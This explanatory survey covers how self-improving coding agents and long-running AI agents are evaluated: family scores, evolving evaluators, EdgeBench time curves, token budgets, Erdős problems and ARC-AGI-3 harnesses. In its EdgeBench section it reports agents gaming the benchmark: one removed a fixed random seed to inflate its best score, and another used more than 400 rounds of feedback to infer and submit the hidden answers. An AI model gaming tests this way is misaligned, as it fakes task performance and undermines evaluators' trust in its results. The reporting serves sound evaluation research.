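In a larger experiment, HGM ran 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised an agent's performance from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 other tasks that the search hadn't used, the improved agent solved 40.1%, up from 34.8%, which is evidence that the gains weren't purely overfitting. A leading human-designed agent with the same language model solved 39.6%, or one task fewer. But the experiment didn't include a DGM run for comparison, so it can't show how much the family score contributed.

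A family score also can't replace a quick test of a new program. A new agent has no descendants, so the search has to make several edits and run many tests before it can score the family. At 517 CPU-hours for about 55 agents, each additional descendant takes about 9 CPU-hours. Even then, the score covers only the generations produced so far. If an agent's line gets worse for three generations before it gets better, HGM will count the early failures against it and may abandon it.

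### Doing without test scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, from a team that includes several of HGM's developers, compares DGM and HGM again, with three runs of each on a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The searches selected agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more demanding benchmark. The team then tested the final agents on two benchmarks that the searches hadn't used. ELITE is the team's own method, which tests no candidates on benchmark tasks during the search:

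| Search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

HGM again finished 1.6 to 2 points ahead of DGM on each benchmark. But both searches gained over 25 points on the tasks used for selection and almost nothing on the others. Scoring descendants on the same 60 tasks as their ancestors can reveal slow improvement, but it doesn't prevent programs from specializing in those tasks.

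In each round, ELITE has the current agent propose seven changes and make each one in a separate copy of its code. A language model then reads the seven versions, works out which changes are compatible, and combines them into a single new agent. The only tests are automatic checks that the program runs and has the parts it needs. Without these checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

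The team also tried testing the seven versions on 30 of the Pro tasks in each round and keeping the best one. In a single run, this reached 91.7% on Pro, but only 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Again, more selection on Pro scores came with better Pro results and worse transfer to the other two benchmarks.

ELITE can work without scores because its language model already contains a lot of knowledge about good software. The blogger's search began with a random generator and had no such knowledge. ELITE can also accept changes that make an agent worse. In one run, performance rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted changes, although two of them lowered it.

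### Changing the test as the agents improve

The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the test together with the solution, as the blogger had suggested. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that long searches with a fixed test stalled because all the strong candidates eventually looked about the same. They named their system after the hypothesis in biology that species evolve against each other instead of toward a fixed standard.

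The system searches for better agents with HGM's family scores, but the evaluators that grade the work, such as a program that reviews research papers, also evolve. If the evaluators changed all the time, scores from different dates would not be comparable. Iacob and colleagues therefore proceed in stages:

1. They keep the evaluators fixed while the search creates and tests agents.
2. At a checkpoint, they compare each evaluator with possible replacements on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. A replacement wins only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher.
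3. If a replacement wins, they erase all the scores that the old evaluator gave and recalculate the family scores.

The fixed examples serve the same purpose as the blogger's kernel. Erasing the old scores is also essential. When the team kept them in a control experiment, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking.

Replacing the evaluator means repeating some earlier tests, so the gaps between checkpoints double to limit the repetition. If every checkpoint required repeating all earlier tests, checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 tests would add 1,023 repeats in total. Replacing the evaluator after each of 1,000 tests would add about 500,000.

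The largest gains came in writing research papers, where no simple test of quality exists. Iacob and colleagues had four automated reviewers judge the papers. On average, the reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers by a writer from a search with fixed evaluators, and 38.8% of those by a writer from the Red Queen search, which used a similar amount of compute. One reviewer came from the Red Queen search, but the advantage doesn't depend on it, since the average acceptance rates without it are about 26% and 42%. A search that used five times as many tokens raised the four-reviewer average only to 40.5%.

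On mathematical proofs, a Red Queen agent from a search of 37.9 million tokens scored 3.73 out of 7, the same as an agent from a fixed-evaluator search of 21.5 million tokens. At 88.0 million tokens, the best Red Queen agent scored 4.33. Red Queen's advantage might take time to appear, but these figures don't show what the fixed-evaluator search would have achieved with 88.0 million tokens. A hand-built system still wrote more complete proofs than agents from either search.

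Iacob and colleagues describe their results as early and based on short searches. They also note that the fixed examples limit the evaluators to qualities those examples can measure. Tying the evaluators less closely to the examples would let them reward other qualities, but would also make it harder to notice a drift toward rewarding something like length.

### A better improver or a better starting point?

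How well an agent's descendants perform also depends on the evidence it has when it edits its code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but gives the agents more evidence. In earlier systems, an agent usually studied one failed attempt at one task before it edited its code. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, it can also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree.

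Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model in which an agent has L components, d of which are faulty, and succeeds at a task only if k particular components all work. The chance of success is ((L - d)/L)^k. With 100 components, 20 faults and 5 components per task, an agent succeeds 33% of the time. The agent learns from a single failure only that at least one of five components is faulty. If two failures have the same cause and their tasks share just one component, the agent can identify that component as faulty. Repairing it raises the success rate by only about 2 points, which a test of 10 or even 60 tasks would probably miss.

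With this method, Liu and colleagues raised an agent's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its language model. The same starting agent can therefore have a much higher CMP in one search than in another, so CMP isn't a fixed property of a program.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) focuses on the agent's skill at making improvements. DGM relies on this skill being much the same as coding ability, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. DGM also uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what to improve next. A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements, and it can rewrite both. The main experiments still choose parents largely by their own task scores, so a change that helps only later generations gets no immediate credit.

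To test whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues had some that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics create agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents did this well, and after a further experiment the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to the part that makes improvements. They say the results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement, because the benchmarks and language models were fixed.

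A family score can't separate these two kinds of ability. Suppose agent X starts at 40% and its best descendant reaches 60%, while agent Y starts at 55% and its best descendant reaches 62%. Y has the better family, so it is the right choice if only the final agent matters. But X's line gained 20 points, while Y's gained only 7. X may be the better improver, or an agent that starts at 40% may be easier to improve than one that starts at 55%.

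Chen and colleagues prove that if each improver works only on its own version of the system, no number of additional runs can show whether one improver is better than another or just had a version that was easier to improve. In one of their examples, two systems both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 on the first and 0.8 on the second. An early improver working on the first system then looks much worse than a later one working on the second, although the two improvers are equally good.

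Their solution is a swap test. A tester gives an earlier and a later improver copies of the same system and the same budget, then compares the results. For example, X and Y could each make 20 edits to the same third agent. Their audit includes four studies that claim a better improver and report such a test. Three favoured the later improver and one had mixed results. In one of the three, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. Another seven studies compared a search in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. That comparison can show that allowing changes helped over the whole run, but the two improvers usually end up working on different systems.

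Whoever runs a swap test still has to decide how many edits to allow. A test that allows only a few would favour an improver that raises scores immediately over one that uses its first change to make later changes more effective, like the second self-modifying learner in the previous section.

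## Do short runs mislead about today's AI agents?

In November 2024, the research organisation METR published RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks. An AI agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had 32. A tester who stopped at two hours would have wrongly concluded that the agents were the better choice for a long project.

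Much stronger models have appeared since, but METR (2026) still considers this "tortoise-hare" pattern typical of most tasks, though it says this could change. One measure METR reviews is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If the agent were learner A from the earlier sections and the person were learner B, the horizon would be about 110 steps. Finding the horizon requires running both until after their curves cross. It has no finite value for an agent that leads at every budget, and if the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either can move the crossing a long way.

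A search for better programs has to rank agents against each other, not against people. The best evidence on how well short runs rank agents comes from a set of day-long tasks.

### Twelve hours on 134 tasks

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's AI research division, ByteDance Seed, tested five language models on 134 tasks, including scientific modelling, software engineering, optimisation, professional documents, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task. The team chose tasks that no current agent could complete perfectly, to leave room for improvement throughout a run.

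Each model had three independent 12-hour runs at every task. The agent worked in an isolated environment with the task materials and could run its own tests there. When it submitted its work, a separate environment scored it on hidden tests and returned feedback, such as a score or a list of errors. The system also scored the agent's work at fixed intervals without showing it the results, so the performance curve includes progress between submissions. An agent's score at any time is the best it has achieved so far, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the averages over all the tasks:

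| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The order of the models is the same at every time in the table, so a tester could have stopped after two hours and still ranked them correctly. Their curves have similar shapes, with four models at 75 or 76% of their 12-hour score after two hours and GLM-5.1 at 70%. The order may also be stable partly because some models started with more relevant knowledge, which can raise a model's score throughout.

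The gaps between the models' scores were less stable than their ranking. GLM-5.1's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from 2.7 points to 6.4. The two-hour scores would have misled someone deciding whether GLM-5.1 was worth a higher price.

A two-hour test is also fairly late compared with the quick tests that worried the Seed AI blogger, which cover far less of a run. After two hours, the agents are a sixth of the way through the run and have made most of their progress.

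### A formula for the average

Zhu and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's average score:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b).

This is the formula Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, with hours in place of computation and a starting score of zero. Its three parameters are the ceiling (Smax), the time to reach half of it (tmid) and the steepness of the rise (b). To reach 90% of its ceiling, a model needs nine times tmid if b = 1 and three times tmid if b = 2.

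For example, the curve through Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 6 and 12 hours has a ceiling of about 55, a midpoint of 47 minutes and a b of 0.93. It comes within 0.4 points of the other three scores in the table. Because b is below 1, the curve also has diminishing returns, which the rising-bandit methods assume.

The developers of EdgeBench explain the formula with a model of how an agent makes progress. They divide the score for a task into many small units, some of which the agent has already unlocked. These help it to unlock others. A program that runs makes debugging possible, for instance, and a proved lemma can shorten later proofs. Let x be the share of the score that the agent has unlocked. Progress is slow when x is small, because the agent has little to build on, and slow again when x is near 1, because little remains to unlock. If the unlocked units help the locked ones about equally,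 whichever units they are, the expected rate of progress is

dx/du = b·x(1 - x).

Here u is the logarithm of time, which comes from an assumption about difficulty. Suppose each level of difficulty contains three times as many possibilities as the level below, and the agent explores them at a constant rate. Getting one level further then takes about three times as long in total, so the level reached rises in proportion to the logarithm of time. Solving the equation gives x = 1/(1 + (tmid/t)^b), and multiplying by Smax gives the fitted curve.

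This argument covers a single task with many small units. The average over many tasks follows the same formula only if the tasks also have similar midpoints and similar values of b. Zhu and colleagues list several ways the assumptions can fail. A few units may account for most of the score, progress may depend on one bottleneck, or a longer run may bring new parts of the score within reach, which raises the ceiling.

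Other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, so the close fit doesn't confirm this explanation. The typical error was 0.390 points for this formula and between 0.398 and 0.404 for three alternatives. A straight line in log time, which never levels off, had a much larger error of 0.717. The researchers acknowledge that the data can't exclude the alternatives and that they prefer their formula for its explanation.

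The choice of formula affects the predicted ceiling more than the predictions for the next few hours. The Weibull curve, one of the alternatives, has a ceiling of 53 instead of 55 when it passes through the same three Opus 4.8 scores. If the 12-hour score were half a point higher, the first formula's ceiling would rise to about 58. The three scores are therefore much weaker evidence of how good an agent will eventually become than the close fit suggests.

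### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Zhu and colleagues tested the formula's predictions by fitting it to the first 6.5 hours and comparing the rest of the curve with the actual scores. The typical error was below one point for all five models.

This is a good result, but the prediction was fairly easy. The first 6.5 hours are more than half the run, and the curves had already flattened. A tester who assumed no change after six hours would have missed the 12-hour scores by only 2.0 to 4.5 points. The formula uses log time, so the forecast can also be measured in doublings. Going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling, whereas predicting a 10,000-second run from its first second spans more than 13.

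Zhu and colleagues also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks, and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks. The formula closely matched these longer curves too, but they had fitted it to the complete runs. The results show that the curves keep the same shape over longer runs, but not that anyone could have predicted the 72-hour scores from the first two hours.

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 came closest to changing places. GPT-5.4 led by 3.7 points after two hours and 3.6 after six, but by only 1.9 after 12. If the gap had kept closing at the rate of the last two hours, GLM-5.1 would have caught up after about 20 hours. The gap may have narrowed partly because GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. But GLM-5.1 also gained 4.5 points in the second half of the run, more than any other model, so the interruptions may not be the whole explanation.

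The ranking of the top agents may depend on how the researchers set them up. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of 1 million tokens, while the other models had 200,000 or 256,000. When Zhu and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 the smaller window on 42 of the tasks, its 12-hour score fell by 4.4 points. That is more than its 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 in the full benchmark, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

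The software around a model can matter as much. In a separate experiment on 14 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 with the standard setup and 31.8 with software that made it set a goal at the start and keep working until it had checked the result. GPT-5.5 gained only half a point from the same change. Because of the service problems, some of GPT-5.4's averages came from fewer than three runs. Still, a longer trial wouldn't correct for a setup that suits one model better than another.

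### What the average hides

The smooth curves appear only in averages over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It reached 52.3 points in the first four hours and then found that its main weakness was its model of the two black holes. Correcting the model raised its score to 59.7 within the next hour. The agent later fixed the signal from one of the two detectors and finished with 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

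A tester who stopped this run at four hours would have missed the largest jump. So a two-hour trial may be enough to rank models across 134 tasks, but not to predict which agent will do best on one particular task. A search that can run only a few tasks per candidate has the same problem. The first version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's test used 10 tasks, few enough that a single breakthrough can change the ranking.

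EdgeBench reports the best score so far, so an agent that ruins its program late in a run keeps its earlier score and its curve never falls. The loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found in neural networks would look like a plateau on such a curve.

A best-so-far score also rewards an agent for trying often. While Zhu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. In a task to predict fluid flow, another agent used feedback from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted them as a table and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission based on physics got 0.165.

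The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, limited the feedback and made agents wait between submissions. They don't claim to have closed every loophole. These cases complicate the advice to run longer trials, since they also give agents more chances to learn about the test instead of the task.

During an EdgeBench run, an agent's model weights, the numbers that a language model acquires in training, don't change. The agent learns only by reading its earlier attempts and feedback, and by leaving files and notes for itself. These curves therefore can't predict how a learner would perform if it replaced its own learning procedure after 12 hours.

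### Learning or luck?

An agent's best score so far can rise without any learning, because each additional independent attempt is another chance to get a lucky high score. To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In the first, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the second, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased between them, and only the best result counted. To estimate the second method's results for shorter times, the researchers averaged the best score over every possible choice of attempts. For example, if three attempts scored 10, 20 and 30, the best score would be 20 for one pair and 30 for the other two, so the estimate for two attempts would be the average, 26.7.

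After 12 hours, the continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the best of the six restarts averaged 36.1. The continuous runs stayed ahead throughout the comparison, so luck alone can't explain the improvement. The restarts also had some help, because the best one was selected using the hidden tests, whereas an agent working without those tests would have to identify its best attempt itself.

However, the 6.9-point difference combines two benefits, because a continuous agent can learn from its mistakes and also keeps its unfinished work. No two-hour attempt can finish a task that requires five hours of programming, so a continuous agent would have an advantage on that task even if it learned nothing. A further test could separate the two benefits by erasing the feedback and notes but keeping the half-written program. The experiment also used only one model, so it doesn't show whether weaker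 models benefit as much from experience.

Keeping the full history of a run can also hurt an agent. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on requests that combined several skills and tools. In long runs, the accumulated history eventually overwhelmed the agents' reasoning and made them unstable. Running several attempts in parallel improved the best result, but the agents often failed to choose the right attempt. More time helps only if the agent can still use what it has gathered. EdgeBench's frequent outside scoring may make that easier.

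EdgeBench also reviews an earlier comparison of agents and people in a programming contest, where the agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving. Zhu and colleagues object that the comparison covered only one domain and few tasks. They add that the human progress looked almost linear, so it may have been only the early part of a longer S-shaped curve. If so, the comparison doesn't show where the human contestants would have levelled off.

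### Counting tokens instead of hours

Testers often limit an agent's tokens instead of its hours. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how scores change with this limit. On about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some solutions took up to 50 million. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

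The extra budget didn't help on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing.

A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens agents needed to complete a task rose with the time the task would take a skilled person. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. When a test with a low limit ends in failure on such a task, the tester can't tell whether the agent lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

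The token limit can change a test's main result severalfold. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

Newer models also gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in these estimates was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A small budget can therefore rank the models correctly but greatly understate the newest model's lead. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

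AISI still considers it an open question whether low-budget runs can predict results at high budgets. It now tests models at several budgets and tries to find the smallest one at which their performance stops improving. This is safer than choosing a limit in advance, but the tester has to run the models beyond that point to know that the improvement has stopped.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The effect of a budget is easiest to see on problems that an agent either solves or doesn't. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

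Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different agent setups. Over all attempts, it solved 5 problems at least once:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
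|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In the benchmark run, Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. With a limit of $200 or 12 hours, Astra would have scored zero, as the other four models did.

A somewhat higher limit would also have changed the result. Astra disproved problem 1 during the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. (This Erdős problem dates from 1931 and concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two subsets have the same sum.) The run could exceed the limit because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572. The researchers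 later recalculated the costs and applied the original limit.

This correction is imperfect because the agent could see its remaining budget. When the agent had actually spent $300, the software showed that it still had about $140. It might have worked differently if it had known its money was running out. METR makes the same point about performance curves in general. The first two hours of a 12-hour run may not match a run the agent expects to end after two hours, because a good plan depends on how much time is left.

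The budget also has to cover translating the proof into Lean, so an agent may find the right argument and run out of money before it finishes the translation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from an earlier Erdős problem. An OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that was missing from Lean's library. A low limit could therefore favour an agent that writes Lean efficiently over one with better mathematical ideas.

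Spending more did not reliably produce solutions. The additional attempts cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems without solving any of them. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so luck mattered as well as budget. All the additional attempts used Astra, so they don't test whether another model would have caught up with a larger budget.

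Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes anyone's solutions, with or without AI, and many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. To learn from these results how much a larger budget helps, a tester would also need to know what each solution cost and how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom note that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out both.

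## Should a test reward fast learning?

The Seed AI blogger complained that a short fitness test checks only whether a program can make progress quickly. Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to make progress quickly. If they are right, a short test measures the right thing, and choosing A over B may not be a mistake.

### Skill per unit of information

The best-known version of this view is in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may play well without that ability, and its skill may show only its programmers' intelligence.

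Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task adds

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the system's score, and its intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. The value is how much the tester cares about that level of skill. Chollet defines the other terms by comparison with the solution, which is the shortest program that does the task well enough:

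- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the new, relevant information that the training offers, added up step by step. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps and a slow one takes 100, the fast learner's experience covers 10 steps and the slow learner's covers all 100.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing from the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

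The last term rewards systems that prepare for situations they haven't met. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns to label points on a line from two training points, -0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The simplest program labels positive numbers true and negative numbers false, but it gets the next point wrong, because -0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Both programs do perfectly in training, so a tester has to try them on new points to tell them apart.

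Prior knowledge counts against a system as much as experience does. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One starts with 0.1 of the solution and needs 0.4 of experience, while the other starts with 0.4 and needs only 0.1. Both score 0.5/0.5 = 1, although the second learned from a quarter of the experience. (The second might score lower in practice, because extra prior knowledge can also reduce the generalisation difficulty.)

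*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes Chollet's definition of intelligence as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience and prior knowledge needed. But Chollet's formula does not include time. He treats efficiency in time, computation and energy as optional additions, so a program that computes for a week after every lesson can still count as a fast learner.

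Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet suggests comparing systems with similar priors, so that testers only need to compare skill and experience.

### How the scoring rule changes the winner

Chollet describes this comparison in two ways. The more intelligent system is the one that has more skill after the same experience, or the one that needs less experience to reach the same skill. These agree if one performance curve is always above the other, but the curves of A and B cross. If every step counts as the same amount of experience, the winner depends on the rule:

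| Scoring rule | Learner A | Learner B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over 100 steps | 54 | 33 | A |
| Average score over 1,000 steps | 59 | 81 | B |
| Steps to reach 50 points | 18 | 81 | A |
| Steps to reach 70 points | never | 150 | B |
| Steps to reach 90% of its own ceiling | 23 | 230 | A |
| Points gained from step 100 to step 200 | 0 | 21 | B |

Even which one learns faster depends on when you measure. A gains more points per step until about step 21, and B gains more after that.

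Chollet adds that both systems must be able to reach the chosen skill level, since he sees no meaningful way to compare the efficiency of systems that end up at vastly different levels. This rules out a threshold of 70 points, which A never reaches. A wins at every threshold up to 59.99, and B gets no credit for the 30 points it can add later.

Chollet defines a system's potential as the highest skill it can reach, and says testers should ask about potential as well as efficiency. A second version of his formula takes this into account by scoring each system on the experience it needs to reach its own potential. Suppose neither learner has useful priors, the task is equally difficult for both, and B needs ten times as much experience as A. Before the tester's values are applied, A's potential of 60 counts as 60 and B's potential of 90 counts as 9. B wins only if the tester values a score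 of 90 more than 6.7 times as much as a score of 60. That could be reasonable in a search for a seed AI, but the tester has to choose those values in advance.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a benchmark that fixes the level of skill and measures how much experience an agent needs to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. An agent plays by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and physics. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

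The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. Reasoning between actions is free. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as the same thing as learning efficiency. To set a human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The baseline for a level, h, is the upper-median number of actions among those who completed it. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scoring formula for an agent that completes the level in a actions:

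level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this penalises unguided exploration quadratically. Unfinished levels score zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

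The weights reduce the penalty for starting slowly. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck. It scores 6/15, or 40%. Another agent takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the first two levels, while it works out the rules, and matches the baseline on the other three. It scores (3 × 0.25 + 12)/15, or 85%.

An agent that starts very slowly can still score zero. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a slower agent would get less than 4% for that level anyway. But agents have to complete the levels in order, so one that is stopped on level 1 never reaches the rest. If an agent needs six times the human number of actions on level 1 and would match people on the other four levels, it would score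 over 93% without the cut-off and zero with it. The first level is meant to be easy, which should make such cases less common.

At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the paper's April revision. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one of the private sets with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

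At its maximum reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A score based on cost would therefore have favoured the humans.

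### Remembering between moves

Both tests used the same model, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% must come mainly from the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

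OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

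OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also show a large effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain may come from how the adapter handles the conversation instead, though the scores don't separate the effects of the two features.

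An agent that forgets what a button does has to press it again, and the extra action lowers its score. A test of learning speed therefore also measures memory. Very short trials would probably hide most of this effect, because an agent has little to forget after five moves. A tester who compared the two harnesses over only five moves might conclude that the choice between them hardly matters.

ARC Prize considers both results informative. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter tests a model with the memory features its provider designed for it. One argument for the adapter is that people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and would probably learn much more slowly too if they forgot it after every move.

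The argument against special harnesses is that a person may have built the solution into them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers developed on a few public games. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The objection is weaker for general features such as retained reasoning and summaries, which OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

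The choice of harness matters most when comparing models. As TNW notes, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but the additional 37 points Astra scored with a different harness don't show that it learns faster than Sol.

### Points gained in two hours

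*EdgeBench* defines learning speed as the number of points an agent gains in two hours. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, it uses 18 of its day-long tasks on which the models had similar scores after a first attempt (an average of 6.87 points, with a spread of 0.97).

By this measure, learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). That is a doubling every 74 days, while a trend line through the two leading models at each release date gives a doubling about every three months. More frequent submissions don't fully explain the rise, because a larger share of later models' submissions also improved their best score.

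The trend can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100. A model that starts at 7 points and gains 40 in two hours could double its gain once, but not twice. After that, testers would need harder tasks to measure faster learning.

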